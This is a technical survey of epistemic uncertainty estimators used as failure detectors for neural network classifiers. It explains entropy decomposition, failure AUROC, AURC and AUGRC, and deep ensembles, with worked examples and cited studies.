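# Epistemic uncertainty estimators for neural networks compared as failure detectors

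## Silent errors, softmax confidence and epistemic uncertainty

An epistemic uncertainty estimator assigns a number to each prediction of a neural network. The number should be high where the network has had too little relevant training data to predict reliably. One use for it is to find the network's mistakes before anyone acts on them, usually when the network is a classifier. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, here benign and malignant. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. After training on labelled examples, it returns probabilities for any input, including inputs unlike all of the examples.

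Some of these predictions are wrong and carry a high probability. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, trained a classifier on skin images from several collections and tested it on images from a hospital left out of training. Some malignant lesions from that hospital were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, so they resembled benign ones. The classifier labelled them benign, and a separate confidence score, trained as an extension to the classifier, was also high. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong prediction that the system accepts because its uncertainty score stays below the alarm threshold. A doctor could have looked again if the score had raised an alarm, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give that chance of human intervention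 as the main reason for wanting such scores.

Safety engineers care about how likely an error is to be noticed because an unnoticed error passes into the next step of the process. In failure mode and effects analysis, a standard tool in safety-critical industries, they rate each way a process can fail from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability, then multiply the three ratings. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) applies this method to an imaging workflow with illustrative values. The product is 5 for hardware failure and 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 for a prediction error from a non-robust model. The 10 means that the failure has a more than 20 percent chance of going undetected. An uncertainty score that lowered this rating to 3 would reduce the product to 72 without making the network more accurate.

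### Failure detectors and softmax confidence

A failure detector scores each prediction and compares the score with a threshold. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) defines it as a classifier paired with a function that gives each input a confidence value. The system passes a prediction on if its confidence reaches the threshold and filters it out otherwise. An uncertainty score fits the same definition once its sign is reversed. Any function that tends to separate wrong predictions from right ones can serve as the score, whatever theory it is based on.

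Whether a given mistake is silent therefore depends on the score as well as on the classifier. Bungert and colleagues show one misclassified image, from a clinical centre outside the training data, for which one score was low and caught the error, while another score for the same model and prediction was high and missed it. Whether a mistake is silent also depends on the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also sends more correct predictions back for review, which lowers coverage, the share of inputs on which the system accepts the network's prediction.

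A calibrated classifier can still fail silently. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 95 percent of the predictions it makes with probability 0.95 are correct. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 such predictions and the system accepts everything above 0.9, about 50 errors go through unflagged. Bungert and colleagues therefore treat calibration and the prevention of silent failures as separate problems.

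The simplest failure detector uses a number that the classifier produces anyway. The last layer of the network computes one real number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities, $\max_k p_k$. Shin and Kim (2026) call it the canonical baseline for predicting failures in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, and describe deployed vision systems that accept a prediction automatically when confidence is high enough and abstain otherwise. The softmax formula uses only the differences between logits and does not measure how closely the input resembles the training data. Two logits that differ by 4.6 give probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01 whether the input is a typical training image or very different from the training data.

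Errors tend to have lower softmax confidence than correct predictions, but the two groups overlap. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) showed this overlap for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Because the groups overlap, every confidence threshold lets some errors through or stops some correct predictions.

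Predictive entropy is a close relative that uses the whole probability vector instead of its largest entry:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ classes, when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, entropy falls whenever softmax confidence rises, so both rank inputs in the same order. With three classes, predictions with the same softmax confidence can have different entropies. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 1 bit and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has 1.5 bits. This matches the benchmark by Bungert and colleagues, where the two scores gave identical results on the two-class tasks (skin lesions and lung nodules) and slightly different ones on chest X-rays and cell microscopy.

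### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the model lacks knowledge or because the data are noisy or ambiguous. The second kind is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a model trained to predict coin flips, whose best possible prediction is a 50% chance of heads however many flips the training set contains. Aleatoric uncertainty also comes from ambiguous inputs, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, from measurement error, and from inputs that leave out something the label depends on.

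Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. For example, a model has epistemic uncertainty about a lesion type that was absent from its training set. The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty predates deep learning, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to risk analysis and reliability engineering.

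Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model and its inputs, as Gillis and Trappenberg stress. Two kinds of lesion may be indistinguishable in a photograph, so more photographs would not help a classifier that receives only photographs. For that classifier the uncertainty is aleatoric, but adding a biopsy result to the input may remove it.

Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matter for catching errors, since a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient when the cause is an ambiguous image. Softmax confidence comes from a single fitted network, which may output extreme probabilities on unfamiliar inputs for no good reason. Another network that fits the training data equally well might output different probabilities. Epistemic estimators are meant to use this disagreement as a warning that neither network provides alone.

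### From one probability vector to many

A single network outputs one probability vector, which shows only how spread out the prediction is. The same 0.5/0.5 output may come from thousands of training examples of a fair coin or from an input about which the training data contain no information.

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty takes a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predicted probability vectors. With two classes, each vector is determined by one number, such as the probability of "malignant", so the second-order distribution is a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. If it is narrowly concentrated at 0.5, the prediction that both classes are equally likely is well supported. A distribution spread evenly from 0 to 1 has the same average, but it represents ignorance of what the probability is. In *probly*, a software package for uncertainty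 methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call an ordinary classifier a first-order predictor, and a model that maps each input to a distribution over distributions, or to a set of distributions, a second-order predictor.

The extra level is necessary because, in supervised learning, the truth a classifier estimates at a given input is itself a distribution over labels, so uncertainty about that truth has to be a distribution over distributions (*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, 2026). An ordinary distribution would be enough if the unknown were a single fixed quantity.

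In practice, estimators approximate the full second-order distribution with a finite number $M$ of sample predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ for the same input, obtained by running several networks or by running one network several times with random changes. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) warn in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that this approximation is coarse. Ensembles of separately trained networks usually have only five to ten members because each requires a full training run, and so few samples will miss rare predictions, which distorts the epistemic estimate in particular.

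### Splitting the entropy

Given the samples, a short calculation divides total uncertainty into two parts. First average the predictions class by class:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^{(m)}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of this average. Replacing the first $\bar p_k$ in the entropy formula by its definition gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_k^{(m)} \log_2 \bar p_k$$

Now write $\log_2 \bar p_k$ as $\log_2 p_k^{(m)} - \log_2 \big(p_k^{(m)}/\bar p_k\big)$ and collect terms:

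$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{mean entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_k^{(m)} \log_2 \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The mean entropy is the average uncertainty within each sampled prediction, and it serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the average divergence of the sampled predictions from their mean. It is never negative and is zero only when all the samples are identical, so it measures disagreement and is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It is also the expected number of bits that the true label would reveal about which sampled model is right. The algebra is not in dispute, but Wimmer and colleagues doubt that the two terms should be called "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

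Three inputs to a two-class problem, with two sampled predictions each, show how the quantities behave. All values are in bits.

| Input | Sampled predictions | Total uncertainty | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.99/0.01 and 0.01/0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Shared error | 0.99/0.01 twice, and the true class is the other one | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

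On the ambiguous input, every sample assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two classes, so mutual information is zero. If these probabilities are correct, any prediction will be wrong half the time. A detector that used mutual information alone would accept the prediction, while one that used total uncertainty, or even the softmax confidence of a single network, would flag it.

The disputed input is where sampling helps. Each network alone has a softmax confidence of 0.99, yet one of the two must be wrong. Averaging their predictions gives 0.5/0.5, which exposes the problem. The entropy of this average is already at its maximum of 1 bit, so it would flag the input without splitting the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The split also shows that the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks, which is useful to someone deciding whether to collect more data but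 less useful to someone who only wants to catch the error.

With the shared error, both samples assign probability 0.99 to the wrong class, so they do not disagree. The total uncertainty is 0.08 bits, as low as for a correct prediction made with the same confidence. Neither softmax confidence nor any score computed from these two predictions can detect the error. Drawing more samples helps only if some of them differ, which is far from certain when all the networks were trained on the same data.

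Smith and Gal also point out that mutual information can never exceed total uncertainty, because the mean entropy is never negative. A confident average therefore forces the epistemic estimate to be low. An attacker who alters an image until the network assigns high probability to a wrong class lowers both numbers. Mutual information can still distinguish between inputs with the same low total uncertainty. Suppose that 99 of 100 samples put all their probability on one class and the last puts it all on the other. The average is again 0.99/0.01 and the total again 0.08 bits, but now all of it is mutual information. A detector that ranks inputs by mutual information would place this one above the shared error, even though the two have the same total uncertainty.

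More formally, mutual information does not quite match failure detection because it leaves out the error that even the best possible predictor would make. Paplhám and colleagues define regret as the part of a model's expected error at an input that exceeds this error. For an exact Bayesian model whose error is measured by log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label), mutual information equals the regret expected under the model's own posterior. Minimising errors among accepted predictions requires counting the best predictor's error too, and Paplhám and colleagues give the ideal score for this as the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. Epistemic estimators can improve a failure detector by making the averaged prediction better, even where their epistemic score is the wrong one to threshold.

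In regression, each sampled network can predict a mean and a variance for the numerical target. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) splits the total variance into the mean of the variances (aleatoric) and the variance of the means (epistemic). If two networks predict means of 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 4, for a total of 5.

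### The families of estimators

The formulas above apply to any set of sampled predictions, and the estimators differ mainly in where the samples come from. Several of them approximate the posterior, which in Bayesian inference is the distribution over network weights given the training data and a prior. The main families, most of which Gillis and Trappenberg trace to their original papers, are these:

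- Deep ensembles (2017) train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their predictions.
- Monte Carlo dropout (2016) runs one network many times with a random part of its units switched off.
- Variational methods fit a simple distribution, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, to the posterior and sample networks from it.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws weights from the posterior by a long simulation, which is more faithful and much more expensive.
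- The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the weights of a finished network, using the curvature of the training loss to set its width.
- Evidential deep learning (2018) trains one network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution directly, in a single pass.
- Distance and density methods measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data, and return a score without sampling any predictions.

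## How failure detectors are scored

Failure AUROC is the most common measure of how well an uncertainty score separates a network's errors from its correct predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, counting ties as half. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct predictions flagged as the uncertainty threshold changes. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

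Suppose a classifier makes 20 predictions, three of them wrong, and two detectors rank all 20 from most to least confident. Detector A ranks one error first and the other two last. Detector B ranks the errors 11th, 12th and 13th. Pairing each error with each correct prediction gives 3 × 17 = 51 pairs. Detector A gives the error the higher uncertainty in 34 of these pairs, so its failure AUROC is 34/51, or about 0.67. Detector B does so in 30 pairs, so its failure AUROC is 30/51, or about 0.59.

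### When the estimator changes the classifier

This comparison is fair because both detectors score the same 20 predictions. Many uncertainty estimators also change the predictions. For example, averaging several networks or training with dropout produces a classifier that makes different errors. Failure AUROC measures only how well the detector separates the classifier's errors from its correct predictions, so it can rise when the classifier gets worse.

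For example, a classifier might make 100 errors in 1,000 predictions and have a failure AUROC of 0.80. A change in training then turns 100 of the correct predictions into errors, all with higher uncertainty than every remaining correct prediction. If the detector still has an AUROC of 0.80 on the original errors, the overall failure AUROC rises to 0.90, the average of 0.80 and 1, while accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent.

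Jaeger and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. ConfidNet is an extra network trained on top of a finished classifier to estimate the probability of the true class. It had the higher failure AUROC (0.889 against 0.875), but its classifier was less accurate (73.3 percent against 75.5 percent). Failure AUROC cannot show which system lets fewer errors through, and reporting accuracy next to it still leaves readers to decide how to weigh the two numbers.

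### Selective risk and AURC

Selective prediction scores accuracy and ranking together. The model abstains on its most uncertain inputs, and the selective risk is the error rate among the predictions it accepts. At 50 percent coverage, detector A accepts one error among ten predictions, a selective risk of 10 percent, and detector B accepts no errors. At 90 percent coverage the order reverses. Each detector accepts 18 predictions, and A still accepts one error (5.6 percent) while B accepts all three errors (16.7 percent).

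A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage, and AURC is the area under it. To compute it, sort the $N$ test inputs from most to least confident and set $e_i = 1$ if prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. Then average the selective risk over all possible numbers of accepted inputs, as in *ShiftGuard* (2026), a comparison of confidence scores for image classification:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

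A lower AURC is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure of failure detection because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the detector's ranking. In their CIFAR-100 comparison, dropout had a lower AURC than ConfidNet (0.0670 against 0.0727).

Some studies plot the accuracy of the accepted predictions against the share rejected. The area under this accuracy-rejection curve is one minus AURC, so it contains the same information. Other studies report excess AURC, which is AURC minus the value a perfect ranking of the same predictions would achieve. Excess AURC is meant to measure only the quality of the ranking, but it still depends on accuracy.

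### The case against AURC

Two years after that recommendation, an overlapping group of researchers argued against AURC. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) accept selective risk as a measure at one fixed threshold, where a patient can read it as the chance that an accepted diagnosis is wrong. They object to averaging it over all thresholds because the most confident errors then dominate the result.

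AURC gives more weight to errors made with higher confidence because the selective risk of an accepted set is its number of errors divided by its size, $k$. When inputs are ranked from most to least confident, an error at position $t$ adds $1/k$ to the selective risk of every accepted set of size $t$ or larger. An error at the top of the list counts as one error out of one, then one out of two, and so on, which adds about 0.0075 to AURC in a test set of 1,000 inputs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight of an error for unlimited test data. The weight is $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of all inputs with lower confidence than the error, and it has no upper limit. It is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking, 4.6 for one more confident than 99 percent of inputs, and 6.9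 for one more confident than 99.9 percent.

AURC can therefore get worse even when failure AUROC improves. On the same predictions, detector A has a better failure AUROC than detector B but more than twice the AURC, because A assigns very high confidence to one error.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors (1 = most confident) | 1, 19, 20 | 11, 12, 13 |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
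| AURC (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.087 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.054 | 0.064 |

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain, had higher accuracy and a better ranking than the predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. Four very confident errors, out of 446, caused the first peaks in its risk curve. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the test data.

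### Generalized risk and AUGRC

An alternative metric, AUGRC, replaces selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted inputs. Generalized risk is therefore the share of all inputs that result in silent failures, meaning errors that are accepted. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, so it measures the average rate of silent failures over all levels of coverage.

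AUGRC follows from accuracy and failure AUROC alone. Draw one input at random, then draw a second and use its confidence as the threshold, which amounts to choosing the coverage at random. AUGRC is the probability that the first prediction is wrong and at least as confident as the second. There are two ways for this to happen:

- Both predictions are wrong, with probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$, and the first is the more confident one, which is true half the time.
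- The first is wrong and the second is right, with probability $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$, and the wrong one is more confident, which has probability $1-\text{AUROC}$.

Adding the two gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

With a perfect detector, only the last term remains, and random scores give $(1-\text{acc})/2$. Improving either accuracy or ranking lowers AUGRC if the other stays fixed. For a single classifier, AUGRC always ranks detectors in the same order as failure AUROC. An error's weight in AUGRC is $G$, so the most confident error possible counts about twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

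Under this formula, a more accurate classifier can have a better AUGRC even if its failure AUROC is worse. A classifier with accuracy 0.90 and failure AUROC 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.0140. One with accuracy 0.95 and failure AUROC 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.0071 + 0.0013 = 0.0084. In 10,000 inputs, that is an average of 140 silent failures for the first and 84 for the second. The second classifier's detector misses a larger share of errors, about 17 percent compared with 14, but there are half as many errors to detect. The first classifier would need a failure AUROC of about 0.96 to match the second's AUGRC.

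Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. The rankings were stable when the test data were resampled 500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. However, on photographs from wildlife cameras, three scores based on dropout had AUGRC values between 0.0428 and 0.0437, so a change of rank among them would mean little in practice.

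### Are confident errors the main hazard?

One defense of AURC is that very confident errors deserve extra weight because no practical threshold catches them. To catch an error with higher confidence than 99 percent of predictions, a system would have to send at least 99 percent of its predictions for review. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) addresses such errors and uses excess AURC as its main measure of ranking.

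But AUGRC also counts such an error as a silent failure at 99 percent of coverage levels. AURC gives it more weight because, at very low coverage, one error is a large share of the few accepted predictions. This suits an operator who will act only on the safest few percent of predictions. Malware analysts, by contrast, can review only a small fraction of incoming apps, so coverage is high. Moderately confident errors then get through as well, and each does as much damage as a very confident one.

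When confident errors are a special concern, counting them separately is clearer. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of toxic-text classifiers, reports the share of errors made with a softmax confidence of at least 0.8.

AURC also counts every error equally, although missing a cancer usually does more harm than sending a healthy patient for another test. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models whose errors do different amounts of harm, proves that two systems can have identical AURC even though one makes its more harmful errors at the confidence ranks where the other makes its less harmful ones. The proof applies to any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, including failure AUROC and the usual form of AUGRC. Generalized risk can account for harm if each error is weighted in proportion to the harm it does.

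### Calibration is a different goal

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. For instance, a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every input has a failure AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. A score of 0.52 for every correct prediction and 0.51 for every error separates the two perfectly but is badly calibrated.

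Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Applying one increasing function to all of a detector's scores can reduce this gap, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so the detector accepts the same errors at every level of coverage. Log loss and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label) depend on both calibration and ranking, so either can improve without the detector finding more errors.

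Calibration matters when a person reads the score as a probability, but it isn't needed to set a threshold. Jaeger and colleagues explain that an operator can use validation data to find a cut-off that leaves, say, at most 5 percent errors among accepted predictions, whatever scale the score uses.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a surrogate task

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means distinguishing inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it. Researchers usually test it by mixing ordinary test images with images from another source and computing an AUROC for how well the detector separates them. This score does not depend on whether the classifier was right. Jaeger and colleagues object that many researchers state failure detection as their goal but test only OOD detection, which rewards a detector for accepting errors on ordinary inputs.

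Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They knew the source of each image, so they could simulate a detector that rejected every OOD image and accepted all the others. They tried it on 27 data sets with two network designs. Even when the OOD images belonged to new classes, so that every prediction on them was wrong, the detector missed more than 7 percent of all errors in most cases, because it accepted the errors on ordinary test images. It did worse when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct predictions on those images.

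The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is unclear. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy fell from 94 to 80 percent. Calling these images OOD would mean rejecting the 80 percent that the network still classified correctly. One of their networks also misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are not OOD under any definition.

Uncertainty scores, even good ones, also make poor OOD detectors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels applies. A network trained on cats and dogs may be unsure about a blurry cat, which is in-distribution, and confident that an aeroplane is a dog. An estimator's OOD result therefore does not show whether it is good at finding errors on familiar inputs.

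### One threshold in use

A deployed system runs at one threshold, so an average over all thresholds can favour the wrong detector. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of epistemic uncertainty for individual classes, reports an example from an experiment with Monte Carlo dropout. The method with the lowest area under the risk curve was best at 50 to 70 percent coverage but missed more critical cases than another method at 80 percent.

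The classifier's accuracy also limits what any threshold can achieve. If a share $p$ of predictions is correct and the system accepts a share $c$, the accuracy of the accepted predictions cannot exceed $p/c$. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to rare-disease diagnosis, where the best of eight small language models put the correct ultra-rare disease first in 4.6 percent of cases. At 10 percent coverage, at most 46 percent of the accepted diagnoses would be correct, even with a perfect detector. An uncertainty estimator cannot raise this limit unless it also improves the predictions.

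An operator therefore needs the miss rate at the chosen threshold, which is the share of all errors that the system accepts. How precisely it can be estimated depends on the number of errors in the test set, which is small when the classifier is good. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 test inputs and the detector misses five. The measured miss rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 22 percent. With ten times as much data and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 8 to 13 percent. Even a detector that catches all 50 errors could have a true miss rate of nearly 6 percent.

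These intervals assume that future inputs resemble the test data. Jaeger and colleagues used an algorithm that picks a threshold to keep selective risk below a target with a stated probability. For ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, the threshold met a 15 percent target on new images from the same source, but the guarantee began to fail when they corrupted the images with blur, noise and other effects. Herzog and colleagues reset their malware thresholds every month, using scores from the previous six months, and still found that abstaining worsened results on the remaining apps for most classifiers. The apps had changed over time, and the least confident predictions were no longer the ones most worth rejecting.

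## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that share a design and a training set but start from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a simpler way to estimate uncertainty than Bayesian neural networks. The procedure has four steps:

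1. Choose the number of networks, $M$. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights and its own random order of the training examples.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, with a loss such as log loss that rewards accurate probabilities.
4. Run every network on a new input, average the probabilities class by class, and predict the class with the highest average.

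The uncertainty score can be the entropy of the average or the disagreement among the members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement as the sum of the members' divergences from the average, which is $M$ times the mutual information.

Older ensemble methods, such as random forests, often train each member on a random resample of the training data, which contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. Random initial weights and data order gave enough variety without it.

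### Correcting errors and flagging them

Averaging the networks' predictions can correct an error or leave it in place with lower confidence. Suppose five networks classify a lesion as benign or malignant. Each network that errs gives the wrong class a probability of 0.95, and the others each give it 0.05. The system accepts predictions with confidence of at least 0.9.

| Networks that err | Average probability of the wrong class | Outcome |
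|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.23 | Correct prediction, flagged (confidence 0.77) |
| 3 of 5 | 0.59 | Error, flagged |
| 5 of 5 | 0.95 | Error, accepted |

Such corrections can lower an ensemble's failure AUROC even though fewer errors remain. In the top row, the ensemble turns one network's error into a correct prediction with fairly low confidence, which looks like a false alarm. The remaining errors are more often ones on which the members agree, and those are hard to detect.

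Ensembles also tend to be less confident overall, which matters when the threshold is fixed in advance. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble classified 57.5 percent of them correctly and a single network 55.8 percent, but the ensemble's average predictive entropy was 81 percent higher. With an entropy threshold chosen on clean images, the ensemble would probably flag more of these errors, even if its entropy was no better at separating errors from correct predictions.

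### Cost and the number of members

Five networks need about five times the training, memory and computation per prediction of one network, although separate machines can train them in parallel. The benefit of each added member shrinks quickly. For the Brier score, the expected value with $M$ members is

$$\mathbb{E}[B_M] = B_\infty + \frac{V}{M}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the predicted probabilities across random starts, summed over classes and averaged over inputs, and $B_\infty$ is the score of an unlimited ensemble. Two members achieve half of the possible improvement, five achieve 80 percent and ten achieve 90 percent.

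Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of one to ten members on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With $V = 0.047$ and $B_\infty = 0.270$, chosen to match their Brier scores at one and ten members, the formula also reproduces the scores in between.

| Members | Error rate | Brier score, measured | Brier score, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.317 | 0.317 |
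| 2 | 20.5% | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.275 | 0.275 |

Adding members may improve ranking more when members rarely disagree. If one in ten random starts produces a network that does not predict a particular wrong label, an ensemble of five has a 41 percent chance of including such a network, and an ensemble of ten has a 65 percent chance. However, a single such network among ten lowers the average confidence only slightly.

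A cascade reduces computation by running the second network only on some inputs. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) ran it on the roughly 20 percent of inputs whose uncertainty under the first network was close to the threshold. With ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and a limit of 5 percent errors among accepted predictions, one network could accept 54.2 percent of ImageNet images. Two networks could accept 57.5 percent with twice the computation, while the cascade could accept 57.0 percent with 20 percent more computation than one network. The cascade cannot use disagreement to catch errors that the first network makes with very high confidence, because those inputs never reach the second network.

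These gains reflect both fewer errors overall and any improvement in ranking. At 80 percent coverage, adding a second ResNet-50 lowered the error rate among accepted predictions from 12.9 to 11.7 percent, a relative fall of 9 percent. In the table above, adding a second member reduced the total number of errors by 8 percent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks, but it suggests that fewer errors overall could explain most of the gain.

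### Why random starts lead to different networks

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's loss on the training data. The loss is low in many regions of the space of possible weights, and different starting weights usually lead to different regions. Networks from two regions can fit the training examples equally well and still give different predictions on new inputs.

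Networks with different weights can make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) therefore compares predictions as well as weights. Networks from different random starts disagreed on many more labels than snapshots of one network at different stages of training. Random starting weights and random data order both contributed to this disagreement, but the starting weights contributed more.

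They also sampled networks from the area around a single trained solution. When they showed CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the samples disagreed much less than separately trained networks did:

| Source of the sampled networks | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
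| One training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

Small changes to a trained network's weights mostly preserve what it has learned, so networks sampled around one solution repeat many of its mistakes. Sampling further away produces more variety, but Fort and colleagues found that it reduces accuracy more than training from a new initialization does. Combining several initializations with samples around each resulting solution improved their results further.

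Networks trained from different random initializations still share some of their errors. Two networks with 90 percent accuracy on ten classes would disagree on about 19 percent of images if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. Fort and colleagues found that real networks disagree less than this calculation predicts.

### What the disagreement estimates

In the Bayesian reading, the trained networks stand in for the posterior. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, approximate the posterior over weights $\theta$, given training data $D$, by

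$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(\theta-\theta_m)$$

Here $\delta(\theta-\theta_m)$ is a distribution that puts all its probability on the weights of network $m$. If training penalises large weights, each network's weights are at a local peak of the posterior, because the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The approximation covers several peaks but ignores their widths, so it can understate epistemic uncertainty. It also gives every peak the same weight, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds it.

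*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) describes ensembles as exact posterior averaging under empirical Bayes, where the training data also determine the prior. This strengthens the case for calling ensembles Bayesian, but it does not show that members disagree more where data are scarce, which a failure detector would need.

In the frequentist reading, epistemic uncertainty is how much the prediction would change if someone repeated the training. The change could come from a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and data order, or from a new sample of training data. An ordinary ensemble varies only the seed. To measure both sources, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, gave the training examples random weights to imitate new samples and trained several networks on each reweighted set. On CIFAR-10, they used ten sets and trained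 ten networks on each.

The part of the mutual information due to new data was smaller than the part due to seeds on all four tasks, with ratios from 0.21 on CIFAR-10 to 0.55 on a set of only 900 skin images. An estimator that captured only the seed part, even perfectly, would therefore miss about a sixth to a third of the total. Ordinary ensembles ranked inputs much as the seed part did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. The link between this method and Bayesian mutual information is less secure, because the proof requires very large samples and assumptions about the model that neural networks may not satisfy.

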